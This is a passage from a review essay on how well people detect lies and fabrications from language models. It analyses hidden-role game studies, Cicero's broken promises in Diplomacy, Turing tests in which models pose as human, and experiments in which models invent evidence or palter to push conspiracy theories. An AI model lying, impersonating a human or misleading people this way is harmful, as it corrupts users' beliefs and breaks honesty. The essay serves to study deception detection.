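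I don't think a rise in accuracy from day to day would show that longer text helps, because later transcripts also contain more night killings, and the mafia never kill their own. In a ten-player game, a reader who crossed off the first two victims and guessed at random among the other eight would find at least one mafia member about 46% of the time by day 3, without reading the discussion. Accuracy could therefore rise even if longer text made detection harder. The random baseline, which allows guesses at players whom the mafia have already killed, is also too easy to beat on later days. On day 1, before any killing, the detector did no better than chance on the model games and only slightly better on the human ones.

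It is also unclear whether the killers or the townspeople made the model games hard for the detector. Every player was GPT-4o, so innocent and guilty players had the same habits of speech, and the detector might have failed because the innocent ones sounded suspicious. The human players may not have tried very hard to deceive anyone. They were paid online workers, and Kao and colleagues discarded 16 of the original 44 games because players didn't vote or had technical trouble.

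Finally, the detector is itself a model and not an especially good player. In one game it accused both River, who was in the mafia, and Elliot, a townsman. It suspected Elliot partly because he had accused and voted against River, even though mafia members seldom vote against each other. Kao and colleagues treat this mistake as a sign of how well the real mafia blended in, but it seems at least as likely that the detector reasoned badly. The study supports a weaker claim than the one it makes. GPT-4 Turbo found GPT-4o's mafia players roughly as hard to identify as human ones, but this doesn't show whether a person reading the same transcripts would be fooled.

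### People at the table

Very few experiments have people judge a model's lies, though hidden-role games seem well suited to it. O'Gara (2023) set out to run one in *Hoodwinked*. Players look for the key to a locked house while one of them tries to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara put the game online, invited readers to play against GPT-3.5, and promised to publish the results later, but the paper includes results only for games between models.

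Those results are still useful because some players see the murder and others don't. Eyewitnesses run by GPT-3 Curie, an early model, voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it. The discussion gave them no information they needed, but it gave the killer a chance to talk them out of what they had seen. Players who hadn't seen the murder became 22 percentage points more likely to vote for the killer after a discussion, presumably because they heard from someone who had. Eyewitnesses run by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly, with or without discussion.

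More capable models were also harder to banish when they played the killer, in 18 of 24 comparisons. The advantage came mainly from the votes of players who hadn't witnessed the murder. If people behave like this, a persuasive model is much more likely to fool a reader who doesn't already know the answer than one who does, but O'Gara has no data on people.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) reports on 21 games of Mafia by text chat, in which 64 people played alongside one agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and chose when to speak. The agent won about as often as the human players, both as mafia and as a bystander. But players win or lose as a team, so this is weak evidence that anyone believed the agent's lies.

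In the hidden-role games studied by Eckhaus and colleagues, players knew that one of them was a machine and had to identify it after each game. They were right 59.6% of the time, whereas a random guess at one of the other players would be right only about 15% of the time in a game of average size. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a sign that people struggled to find the agent. Message length probably helped players, since the agent's messages averaged 11 words and the human players' averaged 4. The question tested whether players could identify the agent, not whether they could tell it was lying. The daytime votes come closer to a judgement about lying, but players tended to vote out whoever had talked the most.

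The closest thing to a direct test used Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and often betray their allies. Roles are public, but each player's plans are secret. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plays the game by writing messages in ordinary English. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases where it lied, including a commitment it never meant to keep and a claim to have a girlfriend.

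In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between Cicero and experienced human players, who knew there was a bot in the game. Players marked every message they received as true or a lie, and marked their own messages when they were lying. They called 14.4% of Cicero's 6,960 messages lies, compared with 7.1% of the 2,276 messages from other people.

The researchers then used a program to find broken commitments, where a player promised a move and did something else. Cicero broke its commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, and people broke theirs to each other in 1.5%. So Cicero received twice as many accusations, though it broke promises about half as often. Even if players had caught all 53 broken promises the program detected, about 950 of their 1,005 accusations would have been about something else.

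Some of those accusations may have been correct. Cicero could have lied about a third player or about how firm an alliance was, which the program doesn't cover. The program also misses about three broken promises in ten, and only about half of the ones it flags are real. A broken promise might also reflect a change of plan, which isn't a lie. Because Cicero writes its messages from a list of planned moves that the software can record, researchers could in principle compare each promise with the plan behind it. Wongkamjan and colleagues used these records to measure persuasion, but they measured deception by comparing promises with the moves players finally made. Researchers can't calculate how well people detected Cicero's lies without a label showing whether each of its messages was a lie.

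The players labeled their own lies, so we can calculate how well they detected each other's. People told other people 45 lies, and the recipients caught 5 of them. They also mistook about 157 of some 2,230 other messages for lies. That gives a d′ of about 0.25, almost the same as the average of 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. With only five lies caught, the true figure could easily be zero or twice as high. Because lies were rare, only about 3% of the accusations between people were right.

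The extra suspicion of Cicero probably arose partly because it was a machine. Players got better at identifying it, with their score rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, where 1 is perfect. They also lied to it more, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to people. This fits the idea that people believe one another partly to avoid giving offense, which isn't a concern with a bot. But Cicero also won 20 of the 24 games, and people might distrust any player who keeps taking their territory.

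### Pretending to be human

In a Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The model has to keep up one lie, that it is human, for the whole conversation. Researchers tell it to do this, so the lie is an instructed falsehood, and someone who thinks a model playing a part isn't lying could raise the same objection. Still, the right answer is known, and people do the judging. They can also ask questions, which gives them an advantage over someone who can only read.

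In early studies, people detected the machine slightly better than chance. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people took the best version of GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games and took real humans for human in 66%. They based their decisions mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. Those who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled follow-up with five-minute conversations, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. People took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, real humans 67%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22%.

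These figures give a d′ of about 0.42 for people telling GPT-4 from a human in the first experiment and about 0.34 in the second, where the d′ for ELIZA was about 1.2. People did slightly better with GPT-4 than they usually do with human lies. The experiments also made people suspicious, since participants judged about a third of the real humans to be machines.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) had each participant talk to a human and a machine at the same time and say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They were right only 27% of the time, much worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some difference between the two partners and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. With the same instruction, participants chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. According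 to *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the published study, the models' performance dropped sharply without the persona instruction, so how easily people can spot a machine depends a lot on its instructions.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a less dramatic result from a Finnish experiment. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make the model easier to catch. In 36 completed games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Across all verdicts, including those judges gave during the conversations, 37% were right, 39% were wrong and 24% were undecided. Fewer judges were undecided by the end, but they were about as likely to be wrong as right.

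Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, found that middle-school students did much better. Groups of three to five students chatted under code names with an equal number of AI doubles, each claiming to be one of the students and copying that student's writing style. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to remove. An AI received 79.3% of their votes on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though worksheets the students had filled in about their slang and interests had made the doubles measurably more like them.

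These figures need some discounting because there were so many doubles that random votes for other players would have hit one 56–60% of the time, and each student could easily recognize the double that claimed to be them. The students could also coordinate their votes, and the improvement between days was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Still, the students clearly did better than chance, and better than the adults in the Turing tests.

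The students changed their approach between the two days. On the first day, many of their messages were irrelevant or chaotic. The share of messages that relied on something the AI couldn't know or do rose from 3% on the first day to 15% on the second. One student asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and another asked for a player's full last name. The first student also asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI answered six, although the students knew that only three of the players were human.

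Two researchers with prior experience of the game later read the complete transcripts with no time limit and identified the AI players about 92% of the time on both days. So the text was enough to expose the doubles, but in these conversations students in the same room had asked questions that an outsider couldn't answer.

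## Telling fabricated answers from true ones

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a single answer and immediately decides whether to believe it. Unlike a townsperson in Mafia, the reader may already know something about the subject. Most experiments on single answers and short texts let readers use this knowledge, which probably explains much of the difference between the experiments' results.

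### Subtle and obvious fabrications

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people in the United States to rate answers to general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that tests whether language models repeat falsehoods that people commonly believe. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each question. For the first, the researchers asked the question and checked the answer against other sources. For the other two, they gave the model the correct answer and told it that it was playing a game it could win by making things up. They asked for subtle changes in one version and substantial changes in the other, with both still believable.

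For example, one question was what color the Sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the answer with a minor fabrication was pale violet, and the answer with a major fabrication was neon green. The last answer also described the color as "a closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

GPT-3.5 had the right answers but was told to write something else, so its false answers were lies. The experiment included no honest errors to compare them with.

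Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated each from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For 212 of the participants, every answer came with the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Called inaccurate, no warning | Called inaccurate, warning | d′, no warning | d′, warning |
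|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 9% | 8% | | |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% | 1.32 | 1.59 |

The d′ figures compare each kind of fabrication with the genuine answers, using unrounded percentages. Unsure readers count as not having called the answer inaccurate.

Participants rated genuine answers highest, then minor fabrications, then major ones, and the differences were far too large to be chance. They could tell fabricated answers from genuine ones to some extent, but much less well when the fabrication was subtle. Without a warning, they judged minor fabrications accurate half the time and were unsure another quarter of the time.

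Nahar and colleagues describe unwarned readers as performing at or below chance, because the readers caught fewer than half of the fabrications of either kind. This seems too harsh, since the same readers called only 9% of genuine answers inaccurate, so they were about three times as likely to reject a minor fabrication as a true answer. They were reluctant to call anything inaccurate, the same truth bias that Bond and DePaulo found in judgements of people.

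The warning improved people's ability to tell fabricated answers from genuine ones. It raised the rejection rate for minor fabrications from 25% to 32%, while the rate for genuine answers went from 9% to 8%. If the warning had only made people more suspicious of every answer, the rate for genuine answers should have risen to about 12%. The improvement is smaller if "unsure" counts as doubting the answer, with d′ rising from 0.59 to 0.69 for minor fabrications and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones.

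Warned readers still judged minor fabrications accurate 46% of the time. They clicked "dislike" on fabricated answers more often than unwarned readers did, but were about as likely to "like" or share them. They saw the warning for only about 16 minutes, whereas regular ChatGPT users see the notice it was based on every day and may well stop reading it.

Readers could have known many of the answers, since the researchers left out obscure topics. They could doubt that the Sun is neon green, for example, without detecting any insincerity. Readers' existing beliefs could also mislead them, because some of the questions concern popular myths. In the genuine answer about Napoleon's height, he was about 5 feet 6.5 inches tall and only slightly below average, while in the minor fabrication he was 5 feet 4 and notably short. Someone who believes the myth would probably prefer the fabrication.

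The wording of the fabricated answers may also have contained clues. The published examples include phrases such as "surprisingly", "recent revelations" and "contrary to popular belief", probably because the researchers had told the model that it could add an exciting twist. Ordinary errors don't come from such an instruction, so readers may find them harder to spot.

When the researchers asked participants to choose from a list of reasons they had recognized fabrications, 71% chose unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. These reasons concern what the answer claims more than how confident or sincere it sounds.

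### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) report an earlier experiment on subjects about which many people have already made up their minds. They had GPT-3 write true and false tweets on 11 topics, including climate change, the flat Earth, vaccines and autism, and homeopathy as a treatment for cancer, and collected true and false tweets by Twitter users on the same topics. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or a machine had written them.

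| Tweet | Judged true | Judged machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 33% |
| False, by a person | 8% | 40% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 40% |

Participants told true tweets from false ones very well, and slightly better when GPT-3 had written them (d′ was about 2.2, compared with 2.0 for tweets by people). The title's claim that GPT-3 disinforms better is based on participants believing 11% of its false tweets and 8% of those by people, a difference that Spitale and colleagues acknowledge is small. Participants also believed GPT-3's true tweets more often, by a wider margin, so they were more inclined to believe GPT-3 whether or not its tweets were true.

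Most of the false tweets were probably lies that GPT-3 was told to write. When the researchers asked it to judge tweets, it called 89% of the false ones false, which is some evidence that it had the right information. That evidence isn't very strong, because it also called 36% of the true ones false, and nobody checked whether it could correctly judge the falsehoods it had written.

A d′ of 2.2 is about nine times the average for detecting human lies, but almost all of it must come from readers already knowing the facts. Most adults have heard that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism, and they can reject a tweet that denies this without considering who wrote it or why. The same participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They judged 37% of each to be machine-written, a d′ of zero.

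The last column shows that people were slightly more likely to attribute a tweet to a machine if it was false, even when a person had written it. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which tested texts by models up to GPT-4o, found a similar pattern, with participants recognizing 58.6% of fake AI-written items as machine-written but only 44.6% of legitimate ones. Text may therefore seem machine-written partly because it seems false. Readers who rely on this impression could easily miss accurate machine-written text.

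Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* correctly judged the truth of 65.8% of the legitimate AI-written items and 75.1% of the fake ones, a d′ of about 1.1. This is half the figure for GPT-3's tweets, but it doesn't show that newer models write more convincing falsehoods. The two experiments used different texts and readers, and the GPT-3 tweets included some about the shape of the Earth, which most people consider settled. Texts about less familiar subjects would lower the score even if the models' writing hadn't changed.

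### Recognizing the machine

Readers can rely less on knowledge when judging scientific abstracts, because someone who hasn't seen a study usually can't know its results. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), four reviewers read a mix of real abstracts and ones written by an early version of ChatGPT. They correctly identified 68% of the generated abstracts and 86% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.55. One plagiarism checker flagged the real abstracts instead, giving them a median plagiarism score of 62.5% and the generated ones 0%, presumably because the real ones were already online.

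The reviewers were judging where an abstract came from, not whether it was true. Any results in the generated abstracts were invented by a program, so in this experiment spotting a generated abstract also meant spotting a fabricated one. In ordinary use, a text's source is often a poor guide to its truth. A scientist can ask a chatbot to tidy up the abstract of a genuine study, and a reader who notices the chatbot's style would be wrong to conclude that the results are invented.

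In the 2025 study *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators with beginner, advanced and expert knowledge read answers to questions about medicines and correctly identified the chatbot's answers as AI-written in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Length alone would have been a good guide, since the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. But recognizing all 70 chatbot answers wouldn't tell an evaluator which of them contained mistakes.

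People do much worse when the answers are similar in length. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used answers from doctors and GPT-3 that averaged 40 to 47 words. Participants identified the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

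### Medical answers and lay readers

Shekar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people notice bad medical advice. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on the website HealthTap, then asked four physicians to rate the accuracy of the answers. Their ratings put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed 96 people a random selection of answers by doctors and by GPT-3, without saying who had written them, and asked whether each answer was valid.

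Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. Comparing the two kinds of GPT-3 answer gives a d′ of about 0.52. Because acceptance rates were so high, small changes in them would shift this figure considerably. It would be 0.35 if participants had accepted 93% of the high-accuracy answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice, with average ratings of 3.85 and 4.00 out of 5.

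Nobody had told GPT-3 to mislead anyone, so these were errors, and few participants would have known the answers. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3's answer was that the operation may help but is not guaranteed to. Nothing in that sentence would make a reader suspicious unless they already knew about the condition.

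The line between high and low accuracy wasn't very sharp, however. An answer fell into the low-accuracy group if three physicians rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated it accurate. Participants who accepted such an answer hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers, and they scored GPT-3's significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of any answer, found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Some of the low-accuracy ratings might therefore reflect a dislike of AI. If so, ordinary readers were better at spotting errors than the d′ of 0.52 suggests.

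Another result suggests that readers noticed some difference. When the researchers told another group that a doctor had written all the answers, that group trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more, but not the low-accuracy ones. The label may have helped only when the answer also seemed good. But the paper makes many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance.

GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer crude mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models too, because these can still give wrong answers. That seems plausible, and the remaining errors might be harder to notice. If so, they will look more like the minor fabrications in the general-knowledge experiment than the major ones, and readers will see fewer errors but probably catch a smaller share of them.

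### What expertise adds

Experts have an advantage because they can compare an answer with what they already know. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool suggested a diagnosis and, in some versions, explained it in ordinary language.

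According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points on the same scale, an explanation helps lay people on balance only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Lay people evidently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones reliably enough to avoid being misled.

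The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who had some medical knowledge, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, so the doctors' advantage seems to come from practice as well as study.

Everyone in this study had a picture of the skin condition to look at, so it didn't test judgment from text alone. A physician could see that the diagnosis didn't match the picture without finding anything wrong with the explanation. Even physicians were more likely to go along with the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion. An expert who reads a chatbot's answer to a question they haven't yet thought about is in a similar position.

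Expertise helps even less against invented references. A lawyer can recognize a wrong statement about a familiar statute, but no lawyer knows every case, so a made-up one can look like a real one they haven't come across. Nahar and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal document and got a fabricated precedent.

### What people say they notice

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. They call any false, inaccurate or misleading output deceptive, whether or not the model has the right information. Most of what their participants describe is therefore error or fabrication, and there is no way to tell how much was lying.

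Participants had most often noticed answers that were too simple (54%), followed by outdated information (47%), factual inaccuracies (40%), misleading implications (27%) and made-up stories (16%). These figures show which faults people notice, and may be a poor guide to how common each fault is. People can easily recognize an answer that is incomplete or omits recent events, but they might miss a well-made fabrication.

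The survey can't show how many people fail to notice deceptive answers, because the researchers recruited only users who believed they had already received one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) gives a rough idea. About 68% of its participants said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure participants said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", which could also be true of many of the 18%.

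Of the participants who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognized it mainly by the poor quality of the content, and only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. So people seldom claim to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to identify a fault in the answer. People usually discover each other's lies through evidence too.

The people Zhan and colleagues interviewed had the most trouble with answers that were partly right. A marketing manager asked ChatGPT for a list of leading figures in her industry and got some real people and some who didn't exist. A software tester found that ChatGPT had cited one paper that didn't exist and given the wrong year for another. The true items in such a list make the false ones more believable, and both look the same on the page.

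A solicitor's account illustrates the limits of expertise. He noticed that ChatGPT mixed up the law of different jurisdictions, and he was the only interviewee who said he checked almost every answer in detail. But when an answer concerned something unfamiliar, he said, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth."

Most people check much less than he does. In the survey, 44% said they checked ChatGPT's answers occasionally and only 9% said they always did. Most interviewees decided whether to check based on how much the answer mattered. This is a sensible policy for people who can't reliably spot falsehoods, because it doesn't depend on the answer looking suspicious. But people may misjudge what matters, or may not know how to check an answer outside their field.

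After discovering a deceptive answer, 54% of those surveyed kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. People who checked every answer were more likely to cut back, while those who checked sometimes tended to continue. Frequent checkers may find more errors, or checking may take so long that ChatGPT no longer saves them time.

Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive people intentionally. One of them, an engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." He may well be right about most of the errors he had seen. But his view also means that if a chatbot did tell him something false when it had the right answer, he would probably take it for another mistake.

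## Conversations with a model told to argue for a falsehood

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain, and the model can then defend a false answer throughout the conversation. Researchers study this by instructing a model to argue for something false and measuring what the other person believes afterwards. Many of the model's false statements are lies, because it often has the right information. A change of belief is only indirect evidence of whether people notice the lying. But people rarely take advice from someone they think is lying, so those who are persuaded probably didn't suspect much.

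### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In most versions of the experiment, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them the information might be inaccurate. They typically sent four or five messages.

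An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all the safety training. Belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. In the second study, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, which was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories. Belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9, depending on which side the model argued. One participant went from thinking it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior to thinking it 99% likely, after the model supplied some invented evidence.

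The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory. A claim counts as false if the fact-checking program scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
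| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of the last four models, which come from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI. More than four-fifths of the claims Gemini and Grok made for the theories were false, but people still moved 16 to 21 points towards believing the theories.

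In the first study, arguing against the theory had one advantage, in that it was more likely to change a person's belief by a large amount. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the model's direction for 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the misleading case for it.

### Whether the listeners noticed

After the conversation, participants rated the AI. In the first study, its average score on a scale from −2 ("unbiased") to 2 ("biased") was 0.14 when it had argued for the theory and 0.19 when it had argued against it, a negligible difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory higher for the strength of its arguments (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10), and they found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI generally rose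 after either conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. Ratings of the standard GPT-4o followed the same pattern.

The misleading model's arguments seemed stronger by 0.33 standard deviations. A person who talked to both models and trusted the one that seemed to argue better would have picked the misleading one about 59% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

Nobody asked the participants whether the model was lying, so their ratings don't show that they couldn't tell. They rated its bias, and a person can think that a speaker is one-sided but sincere, or balanced but making things up. Both models were told to argue one side, so participants who noticed this would have correctly rated both as somewhat biased.

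The choice of participants probably affected the ratings too. Everyone half believed their theory, so the model that argued for it partly agreed with them, while the other model told them they were wrong. Costello and colleagues suggest this is one reason the first model seemed less adversarial, and it may also explain why its arguments seemed stronger. A person who was sure that the Moon landings happened might have found the same arguments absurd, just as people in the GPT-3 tweet experiment rejected most false tweets about familiar subjects. The result therefore applies to people who don't already know the answer, who most need a way to detect lies.

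The fact-checking seems less of a worry. One program split each conversation into claims, and another searched the web and scored them. The checker can't have mistaken obscure truths for falsehoods very often, at least among claims against the theory, because it marked only 4.0% of GPT-4o's claims false when the researchers told the model to be truthful and argue against the theory. In the first study, it marked 26.5% of the claims for the theory false and 11.8% of those against it. The model that argued against the theories therefore wasn't an entirely honest comparison, which may have made it harder for listeners to notice a difference.

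In the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, participants rated the model that argued against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher than the one that argued for it. The abstract and the separate results from the first two studies show the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have reported the direction wrongly, or the newer models in the fourth study may have made a different impression. The near-equal bias ratings in the first two studies are safer to rely on than any general claim that people prefer the misleading model.

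Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, and people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. Both patterns held whichever direction beliefs moved, so frequent users may just have been more stubborn, and not necessarily better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

In the fourth study, participants also wrote a practice social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by about 9 percentage points, a result of borderline statistical significance. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by about 24 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. People who had come to believe a theory more strongly still seemed cautious about repeating it in public. They may have had doubts that the belief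 ratings missed, or they may have worried about looking foolish.

### Misleading people with true statements

In the third study, Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, cutting belief by 11.0 points. Arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of the effect in the first study.

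The instruction also helps show how many of the earlier false claims were lies. GPT-4o made about as many checkable claims per conversation with the instruction as without it, but the share of false claims in favor of a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o could hardly have left out so many false claims if it couldn't distinguish them from true ones. So most of the false claims in the second study were probably lies in the strict sense, and the rest may have been errors.

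Part of the improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model made no real attempt to argue for the theory, despite being told to. In these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory truthfully, its effect was still 64% as large as when it was free to invent things.

So a model can mislead people effectively without saying much that is false. Even in the first two studies, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by listing suspicious coincidences and leaving out their ordinary explanations. Checking each claim would not expose the deception. A person would have to know the subject well enough to notice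 what was missing.

GPT-5.2 behaved rather like the truthful version of GPT-4o, but without that version's instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell among people who talked to GPT-5.2, so they were better protected than the others, but because of the model's behavior rather than their own skill.

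Every participant who had heard the case for a theory then got a correction. They read that the AI had probably given them false information, and then a new chatbot, which could see the earlier conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. The correction cut belief by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemical spraying ended at 10%.

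Encouragingly, this suggests that the false beliefs had not taken firm hold, but the correction came within minutes and told people outright that they had been misled. The result shows that people could accept the correction. Costello and colleagues don't report how many had realized they were being misled before the correction.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A quiz makes it easier to measure how much listening to a persuader helps or hurts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked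 the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful" and that it might come from an AI.

On the general-knowledge questions, the researchers gave Claude the right answer and told it to always pretend to be guiding its partner to that answer. Its arguments for wrong answers were therefore lies, though it told them in an assigned role. About a third of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether the stock market would rise, and for these Claude had to treat its own best guess as correct. A follow-up experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories.

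| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Claude was better than the paid human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a person did. They still avoided the wrong answer more often than not when Claude argued for it, but without any help they would have avoided it on about 70% of the questions.

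The last column, which Liu and colleagues don't calculate, is more useful for judging lie detection. People who talked to a human persuader did exactly as well on average as people who worked alone, and those who talked to a model did slightly worse. If quiz takers could tell when the persuader was lying, conversation should have raised their average accuracy, even if half the advice was false, because each question had only two answers and they could have chosen the other one.

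Accuracy has more room to fall from 70% than to rise, so the averages could hide some detection of lies. The z-scores used to calculate d′ correct for this, at least roughly. On that scale, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 0.40 and its dishonest ones lowered it by 0.40. DeepSeek's honest arguments raised it by 0.29 and its dishonest ones lowered it by 0.49. There is no sign that arguments were less persuasive because they were false. Quiz takers did better with truthful persuaders because those persuaders argued for answers that many of them already favored.

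Quiz takers did become warier of Claude, however. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders, and this gap shrank by about a point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders' influence stayed the same throughout.

Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while a model argued for the wrong one, and so had presumably realized that the advice was bad. From then on, these people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, and DeepSeek's 57.4% of the time, down from 67.0%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, and people who are confident and right may be harder to persuade anyway. But it suggests that suspicion might start when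 a person notices that the model is wrong about something they know, and then trusts it less on everything else. That fits truth-default theory, in which people believe a speaker until something prompts them to doubt.

This kind of suspicion is useful only if the model keeps lying. If a chatbot made one mistake but was otherwise reliable, a user who trusted it less afterwards would reject some good answers.

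### Many claims, few of them checked

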